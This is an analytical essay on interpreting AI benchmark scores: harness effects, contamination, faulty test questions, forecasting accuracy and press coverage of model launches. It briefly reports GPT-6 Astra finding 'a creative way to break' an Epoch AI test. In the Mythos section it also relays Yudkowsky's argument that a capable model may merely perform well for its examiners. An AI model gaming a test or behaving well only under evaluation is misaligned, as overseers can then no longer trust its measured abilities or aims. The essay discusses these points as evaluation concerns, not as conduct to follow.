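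The adapter is legitimate by Chollet's standard, and 99.9% is the better guide to what a customer can get out of Astra. But it is a poor measure of how much Astra improved on Sol, because nobody has published a score for Sol with the adapter on the same games. The closest available figure is Sol's 38.3% on the public games. Even if retained reasoning would also have added about 25 points to Sol's score on the private games, the new model would account for roughly 67 of the 92 points, well over half of the advertised gain.

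The harnesses that Chollet rules out can raise scores even further. Two weeks before Astra came out, NVIDIA (2026) built one that raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues at a start-up and two American universities, had reported 95% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan its moves. ARC Prize has not verified the result, and the score is somewhat inflated because the group reran games that went badly at a higher effort setting and kept the better score.

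Sol could already play most of the public games well when a harness gave it instructions for learning them. Astra needed no such instructions. ARC Prize found that it turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them, which is close to what Zeng and colleagues' harness had made Sol do. Part of the jump therefore comes from Astra using on its own a method that Sol had needed the harness to supply. That is real progress, but it is less sudden than the rise from 7.8% suggests.

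The two harnesses rank the same models differently in results from the autumn. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the standard scores for the three newest models, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists their higher scores.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
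| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra has the best score with an adapter, while Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points without one. Scores with an adapter are now too close to the maximum to measure further progress, so the standard scores without one are more useful. For example, the standard score rose by about eight points from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, an improvement that could not be seen in the adapter scores.

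The scoring rule also affects how to interpret scores near 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%, because the rule compares the number of moves taken with a good human performance and squares the ratio. Someone who finished every level with 44% more moves than this baseline would get 48%. If OpenAI's estimate is right, Astra's 62.7% is already better than a typical person's score. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra took about half as many moves per level as the median human, according to Buntz. ARC Prize called this a step change, but added that the games are bounded and predictable, unlike open-ended work.

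### o3 before and after its release

The same thing had happened on a smaller scale with o3. When OpenAI presented the model in December 2024, it reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, where no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI tested the version OpenAI released four months later and got about 10%.

Epoch AI suggested several explanations for the gap between its result and OpenAI's. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more computing at answer time. It also probably tested o3 on the 180 problems that existed in November 2024, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290. OpenAI later listed o3 at 16% with Python in its results table for GPT-5. Depending on which score is used, the gain over earlier models was between fivefold and twelvefold. Even the low end is a large jump, but anyone relying on the announcement would have expected more than twice the score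 Epoch AI measured.

Many people suspected that OpenAI had an unfair advantage beyond a generous computing budget, because it had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI did not disclose this until the day of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems learned of it only then. OpenAI had access to all the problems and solutions except a minority that Epoch AI held back, and only a verbal agreement barred it from training on them. Epoch AI later accepted that it should have been more open.

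There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. The drop from 25% to 10% is, if anything, mild evidence that it didn't, because a smaller computing budget hurts a model that works out its answers more than one that has memorised them. But the released o3 was a different model from the one announced, so this argument is weak. Even if nobody abused the arrangement, it was a bad one because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept to it.

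The changes between the two versions of o3 are better documented for ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the grid puzzles. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

| Model | Setting | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | high computing | 88% |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | low computing | 76% |
| o3 as released, April 2025 | medium effort | 53% |
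| o3 as released, April 2025 | low effort | 41% |

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the preview and the released model were different. The preview handled only text, while the released model also took images and had further training for chat. The preview could use far more computing than OpenAI offered to customers. It had also trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while the released model had no direct training on that dataset.

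Training on the dataset was legitimate, because ARC Prize publishes many of its puzzles for developing systems and scored o3 on others that are not public. However, the preview was trained on puzzles in this format while the product was not, so the two scores do not measure the same thing. ARC Prize's results cannot separate the effect of this training from the effect of the extra computing.

The released model answered only 37 of 100 puzzles at high effort, too few to give a score, and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize warned against using that percentage because the answers that came back first tended to be for the easier puzzles. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give 30%, and counting them all as right would give 93%, so the run provides almost no evidence about whether the released model could have matched the preview.

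Most models that reasoned in a single chain of thought had scored no more than about 30% on ARC-AGI-1. The preview scored 58 points above that level, while the released o3 scored 23 points above it at medium effort. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the released o3 stayed below 3%. By the summer of 2026, ordinary releases from several companies were scoring above 97% on ARC-AGI-1, and in November GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The December 2024 announcement was therefore accurate about where reasoning models were heading, but it was misleading about what customers would have in April.

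### New contests and full proofs

A simple way to rule out leaked questions is to test a model on an exam that did not exist when its developer trained it. OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024, two months before students took the 2025 AIME. By OpenAI's figures, o1 scored 74% on the 2024 papers and 79% on the 2025 ones, while o3 scored 92% and 89%. Leaks of the 2024 papers therefore explain little or none of o1's lead over GPT-4o.

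Not every model passed the same check. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project that tests models on new competitions as soon as the problems appear, found strong signs of contamination in scores on the 2024 AIME, but the leading models still did very well on the newer contests. Using new contests doesn't fully rule out contamination, because their problems can resemble older ones. Readers soon found near copies of a few of the 2025 questions that had been online for years.

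The gains held up much less well when people also marked the working. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave several reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad within hours of the contest. The problems require complete proofs, which experienced human judges marked. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the marks, and all the others earned less than 5%, including models that could solve most of an AIME paper.

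AIME scores had therefore greatly overstated how well the models of early 2025 could do ordinary mathematics, where an answer is worth little without an argument. This was probably because training rewards a correct final answer however the model reaches it. But unreleased models soon closed the gap. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an unreleased model had scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Publicly available models were still earning less than 40% of the marks on the same problems.

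Unsolved problems now provide the cleanest test, since they have no solution to leak. Faisal mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. But such results don't yield a percentage, so they can't be used to measure how much better one model is than the last.

### Private questions

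A company's model has to see a question to answer it, so testing the model can expose secret questions to the company. ARC Prize calls the set it uses for commercial models "semi-private" for this reason. It requires companies not to retain the data, replaces the benchmark about once a year, and monitors the difference between scores on public and semi-private puzzles. It keeps a third, more closely guarded set for its competition.

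ARC Prize considers the public ARC-AGI-3 games harder than the semi-private ones and expects lower scores on them. GPT-5.6 Sol instead scored higher on the public games, with 13.3% against 7.8%. It might have been trained on them, but the gap is too small to show a leak. There are only 25 public games, so the gap amounts to less than one and a half games, and it is well within the 15 points that ARC Prize tolerates when it checks outside submissions.

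The competition tests systems more strictly on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The winning systems can run offline, and ARC Prize scores them on the set that almost nobody has seen. The best score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, according to Faisal. The builder of the 2026 entry designed it for these puzzles, so its score is weak evidence of general ability. But it shows that a system can score above 90% without having seen the questions, which makes the similar scores of the commercial models more believable.

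### Faulty questions

Leaked questions inflate scores, but errors in a test usually lower them. If 10% of an answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 90%.

Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after errors were found in 42% of the problems, even though professional mathematicians had written and vetted them. Not every error makes a problem impossible to get right, but probably no model could have reached 98% on Tier 4 under the old answer key. In this case, correcting the test allowed a larger gain to show.

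ARC-AGI-1 may have a few bad puzzles of its own. In ARC Prize's table, ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all score exactly 98.5%. The last 1.5% seems more likely to consist of puzzles that are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key than of one very hard puzzle that all ten fail. If so, the real ceiling is 98.5%.

SWE-bench Verified had both faulty tests and leaked questions. Before OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, it examined 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. About 59% of those 138 had serious faults. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and others checked for behaviour not described in the bug report. OpenAI also found that leading models from three companies, including its own, could in some cases reproduce the original human fix or details of the task word for word, which means the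 material was in their training data.

Together, the two findings make high scores on the test hard to trust. If no model could honestly pass the roughly 82 faulty tasks, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the leading models were already at about 81%. A model that scored much higher might program better or might just have memorized the answers. OpenAI concluded that further gains mostly reflected exposure to the benchmark. The earlier rise, from 3% for GPT-4 Turbo to 75% for GPT-5, is too large to dismiss in the same way, but it is now impossible to tell how much of it came from leaked fixes.

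In October 2026 Elliot Stewart announced Benchmark Reviews in Epoch AI's newsletter. This series of audits sorts benchmarks into verified, flawed, and those with too little information to judge. Until recently, anyone checking whether a benchmark was sound had to search for scattered complaints about it. According to the same newsletter, GPT-6 Astra had found "a creative way to break" one of Epoch AI's own tests, based on board games. Stronger models will presumably find more loopholes, so a test that has passed an audit may need another audit later.

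### Getting the same question right every time

Most launch scores measure how often a model is right on one try. The share of questions it would get right every time it was asked can be much lower, even when the single-try score is close to 100%.

If a model has a 97% chance of getting each question right and its mistakes fall at random, it will get a question right five times in a row only 86% of the time. If it instead always fails the same 3% of questions, that figure stays at 97%. A single-try score can't distinguish the two cases. The single-try score is what matters to someone who asks once and checks the answer, but consistency matters more to someone who leaves an agent to handle thousands of similar cases.

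## What forecasters expected

Another way to judge a gain is against what informed people predicted before the model existed. A score far above the predictions may mean that progress sped up, or only that the predictions were poor. The first well-documented case of forecasters being wrong about a hard mathematics test came two years before reasoning models.

### The MATH surprise of 2022

In August 2021, the best score on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, was 6.9%. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created MATH, commissioned professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict progress on it and three other benchmarks. They expected the best MATH score to reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022. It reached 50.3%, Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

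The forecasters expected a gain of 0.67 in log-odds, and the actual gain was 2.61. That is close to the 3.04 that o1 later gained over GPT-4o on the AIME, although the two tests may differ in how steeply scores rise with capability. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text but no reasoning training, set the new record.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a bad job. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter, and the prize was only $5,000 per test, spread over four years of questions. But Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast, had no such limit and was also too cautious. It gave about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

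The miss looked worse because Google published Minerva's result on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

Forecasts for the following June were better, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). GPT-4 had come out by then, and models based on it held the records on both MATH and MMLU, the general-knowledge test. Both scores fell well within the ranges Steinhardt had published a year earlier, but Hypermind's forecasters again put MMLU far too low.

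### Olympiad gold and the Millennium problems

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in those threats, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to what later happened.

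| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The gold medal was the biggest surprise of the four. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that the olympiad's president said the organisers could not validate the companies' methods or how much computing they used, so it is somewhat uncertain how well the result compares with a human medal.

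Expectations had also risen a lot before the contest. After o1's launch but before the result, traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* put the chance of gold by the end of 2025 at 45%. The medal was therefore much less surprising by that market's odds than by the 2022 forecasts. Forecasters in 2022 had to account for inventions that nobody had announced yet, so their figures are a poor guide to how sudden the 2025 result was.

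Experts then underestimated AI's progress in mathematics again. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its newer panel when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts in August and September 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, and AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports a median of 20% by 2030.

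By November 2026, AI had solved two of the problems, the Navier–Stokes question and the Riemann hypothesis. Only 23% of the panel had expected models to master FrontierMath by 2030, but GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of its hardest tier in September 2026. Murphy and colleagues had noted that nearly all the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about, and in mathematics the company heads have so far been closer to what happened.

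### The 2025 survey

AI Digest collected the largest set of forecasts for the early reasoning era, asking 421 people around the end of 2024 to predict scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | After o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
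| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

RE-Bench is not a percentage. On its scale, 0 is the starting code that a model receives and 1 is an expert's solution.

These are good forecasts, and they covered a year in which most leading models became reasoning models. Many respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For Cybench, 70% of these ranges contained it, and for SWE-bench Verified, 87% did, so the respondents as a group were roughly as uncertain as they should have been.

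The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because two errors happened to cancel. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. Before the announcement, the median was about 30% below the eventual score, and afterwards it was about 10% above it. Cotra, who finished third, entered predictions a week before the announcement and overestimated progress on almost every test except FrontierMath.

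The biggest surprise was therefore o3 itself, and people who had seen it expected slightly too much. The article's writer had thought 75% was a reasonable forecast for FrontierMath, and later blamed this partly on reading too much into o3. The starting score of 24% was OpenAI's figure, but Epoch AI's own tests, which often give lower scores, determined the final score.

The respondents were not typical of the public. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Expecting this so early does not seem to have affected their accuracy much, since respondents who gave later dates scored about as well on the benchmark questions.

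### Forecasts that were too high

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test, fell short of forecasts twice. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), so the gain was less than a fifth of the predicted 13 points.

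Faulty questions may explain part of the second miss, at the end of 2025. Epoch AI doubted this at the time because models had, between them, solved 87% of the problems. But OpenAI's audit two months later suggested that a model could legitimately solve only about 84%, and some of the solutions behind the 87% figure may have relied on leaked fixes. If so, the survey's forecast of 88% was out of reach. The miss in mid-2025 needs another explanation, because 74.5% was well below any such limit.

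The AI Futures Project estimates that, across all the scenario's numerical predictions, actual progress moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the published graph, which contained an error.

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated roughly when the rapid scaling of reinforcement learning for reasoning models would end. OpenAI had used ten times as much computing for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, and had released the two models four months apart. DeepSeek R1's reasoning training took roughly 6 × 10²³ operations, while the largest training runs overall took more than 10²⁶, about 170 times as many. At a tenfold increase every three to five months, reasoning training would close that gap in seven to eleven months.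 Its growth would then fall to about fourfold a year, and progress might slow too.

The ECI showed no such slowdown by mid-2026. But the forecast was conditional, and Epoch AI had acknowledged that better data or algorithms might account for most of the gains. Developers rarely publish their training budgets, so outsiders can't tell whether the computing power used for reasoning training leveled off.

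Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* repeated the prediction with a later date. It estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures still imply tenfold growth, so the prediction will hold only if growth slows in 2027.

### Task length and coding in 2026

Most forecasts for 2026 were too low. In August 2025, when the longest time horizon was just over two hours, traders on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR* (2025) put a 69% chance on no model released in the following year reaching 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

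Cotra published a forecast on 14 January 2026, when the record time horizon was just under five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and that trend pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by December. Recent growth looked faster, so Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. On 5 March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the software forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed that the true horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

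METR's November estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week. Taken as 40 hours, that is at the upper edge of Cotra's January range and well short of the March guess. Going from five hours to 24 takes 2.3 doublings, and going from five to 40 takes about three, so the January forecast was off by less than one doubling. That is no more than the usual uncertainty in a single model's horizon, and METR changed its tasks in the meantime. Models newer than Astra may be closer to the March figure.

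Some forecasts proved too low even sooner. In late 2025, the expert panel predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

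The experts were probably too cautious, but by much less than the apparent five years of progress in a few weeks suggests. A reader's comment on the article points out that the section had only 15 problems. The previous leaders had solved one each, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in twenty, and the forecast concerned the best result of any model, which makes a lucky high score more likely.

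The panel's next forecast of this kind was nearly met before the survey ended. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted that the longest horizon at 80% reliability would rise from 1.5 hours to about 3.5 hours by December. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, at 3 hours 6 minutes. The 80% horizon is an unreliable measure, so this comparison deserves less weight.

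Forecasters underestimated progress on tasks where models may not write out any working. Researchers fitted a trend to models released up to April 2026 and predicted that time horizons on these tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra scored close to the maximum on these tests, but even the low end of the paper's wider range, 8 minutes, is above the 2028 forecast. Longer written reasoning can't explain this gain, though reasoning training might.

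### What a missed forecast reveals

In log-odds, the errors look like this. A plus sign means that the score exceeded the forecast.

| Test | Forecast for | Starting score | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | June 2022 | 7% | +1.94 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 2026 | about 7% | at least +1.11 |
| Cybench | end of 2025 | 35% | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | end of 2025 | 25% | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath | end of 2025 | 2%, or 24% after o3 | +0.03 |
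| SWE-bench Verified | end of 2025 | 55%, or 72% after o3 | −0.55 |
| SWE-bench Verified | mid-2025 | 72% | −0.66 |

The largest forecasting error dates from before reasoning models. Forecasters underestimated progress most in mathematics, at least when they forecast several years ahead. Their coding forecasts were too low on one test and too high on another. There is little evidence on science forecasts, but respondents to the 2025 survey gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical and similar weapons to "high" that year, which it did. Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half.

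Part of this pattern comes from where each test started. Suppose a model's log-odds on a test rise by 1 every year. Starting at 2%, its score would rise to 5%, 13%, 29%, 53%, 75% and 89%. If a forecaster always expected last year's gain in points to repeat, the forecasts would be too low for three years and then too high, even though the log-odds rose steadily. Similarly, the real forecasts were too low on tests where models started with very low scores, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, where scores were already high.

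Forecasters also have little data on new benchmarks. In 2021 they had MATH results from only a couple of older models. One reader of Steinhardt's article suggested looking instead at how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks, such as LAMBADA, a word-prediction test where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who knew that history would still not have predicted 50% on MATH, but would have considered it more likely.

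In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extrapolated the current trend, so a result above the trend line is better evidence of faster progress than a result above their forecasts. Cotra's January forecast for Epoch AI's combined index was close to a continuation of the trend. The record was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and Cotra predicted 169 for December. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. The extra five points equal about four months of progress at the earlier rate, which is a modest acceleration if later changes to the index explain little of the gap.

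## How the press and the public respond

Reactions in the press and online have followed the measured gains only loosely, although they are harder to compare with those gains than forecasters' numerical predictions are. GPT-5 scored three points more than o3 on the ECI, and many commentators took it as a sign that AI had reached a plateau. GPT-6 Astra scored four points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's president presented it as the start of an era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do most of what a skilled person can.

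### o1 and o3

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, news reports repeated one comparison from its announcement. GPT-4o had solved 13% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and o1 had solved 83%. The exam was the 2024 AIME, and both scores came from votes among 64 answers to each problem. The version released to customers, o1-preview, solved 45% with one attempt per problem. OpenAI gave these details the same day in a longer technical post, but people who read only the short version would have expected nearly twice the score that o1-preview achieved.

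Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more cautious than much of the coverage. He wrote on launch day that o1 was still flawed and seemed more impressive on first use than after more time with it.

o3 caused more excitement in December. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, wrote the next day that the company's "most fervent believers" thought AGI had already arrived. Hints from OpenAI's staff kept the rumours going into January. Altman himself had posted a six-word story, "Near the singularity; unclear which side", as Fortune (2025) recalled. The singularity is a hypothetical point after which AI progress runs away from human control. Less than three weeks later, Altman complained that the hype was out of control, said OpenAI had not built AGI, and told fans to cut their expectations by "100x", Fortune (2025) reported.

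The dispute over OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath broke out in January, and Epoch AI published its much lower score for the released o3 in April. BusinessGhana reported the lower score alongside two other disputes from early 2025. Critics had accused xAI of publishing misleading charts for its Grok 3 model, and Meta had admitted promoting scores from a version of a model that was not available to developers. The lower score did not settle the argument about AGI. The economist Tyler Cowen declared the released o3 to be AGI in April, then said a day later that he didn't mind if others called it something else.

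### DeepSeek R1 and the stock market

DeepSeek R1 moved share prices more than any other release covered here, although it was not clearly better than the best existing model. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME to o1's 79.2%, and scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond to o1's 75.7%. DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025, and anyone could download it. A week later, with DeepSeek's app at the top of Apple's American download chart, shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell 17% in a day. Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then, and the Nasdaq index fell about 3%.

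Investors were reacting to headlines that a Chinese company had matched OpenAI for less than $6 million, which suggested that developers might need far fewer of Nvidia's chips. The figure came from DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3, the pre-trained model on which R1 was built. It covered the rental value of the chips used in V3's final training run, and DeepSeek had stated that it left out earlier research and experiments. It was therefore a mistake to compare it with an American company's entire AI budget. DeepSeek later put the additional cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, which isn't comparable with an entire AI budget either.

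The $6 million figure had also been public for a month before the shares fell. The new information was that a cheap base model could become a good reasoning model. That result is real, but it doesn't clearly imply lower demand for chips, because reasoning models use much more computing for each answer and cheaper models attract more users. Nvidia's shares recovered about half of the loss the next day and reached new highs that summer. The fall is evidence of how investors understood DeepSeek's costs, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how much better R1 was than earlier models.

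### GPT-5 and the talk of a plateau

OpenAI raised expectations for GPT-5 before and during its launch on 7 August 2025. Altman compared using it to talking with an expert with a PhD. In the launch presentation's chart of SWE-bench Verified scores, the bar for o3's 69.1% was no taller than the bar for GPT-4o's 30.8%. Altman admitted the mistake, and OpenAI corrected the chart in its written announcement without changing the scores.

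Most of the complaints that followed were about the product, including two problems that benchmarks don't measure. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, and users who liked its manner objected so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. A component meant to send each question to the right version of GPT-5 also failed on the first day, so many people got weaker answers than the model could give.

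Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" in a newsletter article that drew hundreds of votes on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. One commenter objected that critics were ignoring GPT-5 Pro, the most expensive version, which had easily beaten the best models from xAI and Anthropic in the commenter's own tests. The commenter also thought the standard GPT-5 was mainly a way for OpenAI to cut costs as it tried to reach a billion users. If that is right, the model most people tried was not the best OpenAI could build.

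Futurism wrote that the launch appeared to confirm, at least partly, critics' suspicions that AI was nearing a plateau. It also quoted a better argument from Marcus, who granted that the 2025 models did better on benchmarks but had not heard many companies say they were much more useful than the 2024 models. Higher scores don't refute that argument, because it is about usefulness. Capability, though, did not plateau over the following year, as the record on the ECI kept rising at about 15 points a year.

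### Claude Mythos Preview

Reactions to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 centred on danger. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. The company first gave access to selected organisations so they could repair their systems. Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Mythos* that no developer had initially withheld a model in this way since OpenAI's GPT-2, and that GPT-2 had turned out to be harmless.

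Few outsiders could test Mythos, so commentators had to decide whether to believe Anthropic. Mowshowitz did, because the company had shown numerous real bugs and won the cooperation of large technology and security firms, and a false claim would quickly have backfired. These are good reasons to believe the ability was real, but they don't show how large the improvement was. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage at finding them was unclear.

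Other sceptics accepted the gain but worried about it. Anthropic had called Mythos its best-aligned model, meaning that its behaviour best matched what its developers wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, replied that the cleverest candidate for imperial China's civil service would also have written the best essays on Confucian ethics. On this view, a more capable model is better at predicting what its examiners want to see, so its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about its aims. Drake Thomas of Anthropic answered that the company had been fairly open in its report about how inadequate its methods would be for much more powerful systems.

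In the same report, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Mowshowitz stressed that this does not mean research moved four times as fast. More output per person brings diminishing returns when computing and other resources stay the same, and Anthropic estimated that even doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large.

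### GPT-6 Astra and 99.9%

At a briefing on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap" and ended by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The news site EconoTimes (2026) pointed out that the launch post gave no result on GDPval, a test of such work in 44 occupations. The post reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but the ARC Prize Foundation said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that evidence for AGI was still lacking.

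The next day, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that Astra had scored 99.9% on a test where its predecessor had scored 7.8%. The two scores came from different harnesses, and Astra scored 62.7% on the one used for its predecessor. ARC Prize had published both of Astra's scores on launch day. The Next Web warned that all the numbers came from OpenAI and that nobody had independently reproduced them. That warning did not fit this score, because ARC Prize had run the test itself, and it did not tell readers that the comparison was unequal.

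Other outlets handled the comparison differently. *The New Stack* printed both of Astra's scores side by side the day after the launch. In China, *AGI来没来不好说，但GPT-6真把Token省下来了* (roughly, "Hard to say whether AGI is here, but GPT-6 really does save tokens"; 魏, 2026) described a leap "from 0 to 100" and asked whether AI had become human in three months. It then explained the effect of the harness and gave the lower score. It also said that people easily score 100 on the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would get 48%.

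The Next Web later corrected itself in an article on the two harnesses, acknowledging that the comparison "ran widely, and it ran here", and that a follow-up story had described Astra as equal to humans on the same basis. It called 62.7% against 7.8% the like-for-like comparison and "an enormous jump". The correction is fair, but it omits what the older model would have scored with OpenAI's preferred harness. By late October, EconoTimes had both scores in its headline.

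Some commenters in the Hacker News discussion of the launch were suspicious. One called the results "harnessmaxxing", and another complained that OpenAI's video cut away just before the model would have had to do anything impressive. But a third thought Astra showed progress about twice as fast as they had expected six months earlier. The programmer Simon Willison called the ARC-AGI-3 score the most impressive result, but noted that he had not tried Astra and that its rival Claude Fable 5 had no published score on the test.

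### Five changed figures

OpenAI also changed its launch post after publishing it. Forlini (2026) found the changes by comparing archived copies (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*). The timing comes from IT之家's Chinese summary of that article, *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026). The post first appeared shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, and OpenAI then took it down. Altman and the company shared links that did not work for many people. When an archive captured the page again at 5:20 p.m., five numbers were different. OpenAI blamed the delay first on its publishing software and then on an internet outage. It said it could not disclose why it had withdrawn the post, but that the reason had nothing to do with the scores.

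Two of the five changes, to Astra's hallucination rate and to Claude Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score, made Astra look better. OpenAI later reversed the first completely and the second in part. The other three went against Astra. Two Anthropic scores on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, went up, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, which narrowed Astra's lead over Sol. This count doesn't support TNW's claim that the pattern ran "mostly one way". TNW also calls the hacking test ExploitBench, which may be wrong, because its own launch story had given Sol 78.5% on that test.

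Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy called the practice "benchmaxxing", meaning rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. They also found that OpenAI's technical report gave hardly any detail about its hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that works on evaluations, replied that scores often change in the last hours before a launch because companies are still settling the model version, the harness and the grading. Chen suggested that companies say what they changed whenever they revise a published score. That seems the most useful proposal, because outsiders could then check a revision without guessing at its motive.

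### Enthusiasts and sceptics on Astra

OpenAI's launch post became the company's most-liked ever, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The newsletter called Astra "too good" because no model in ordinary use could meet the expectations it had raised. It added that nobody, not even Marcus, denied how impressive the demonstrations were.

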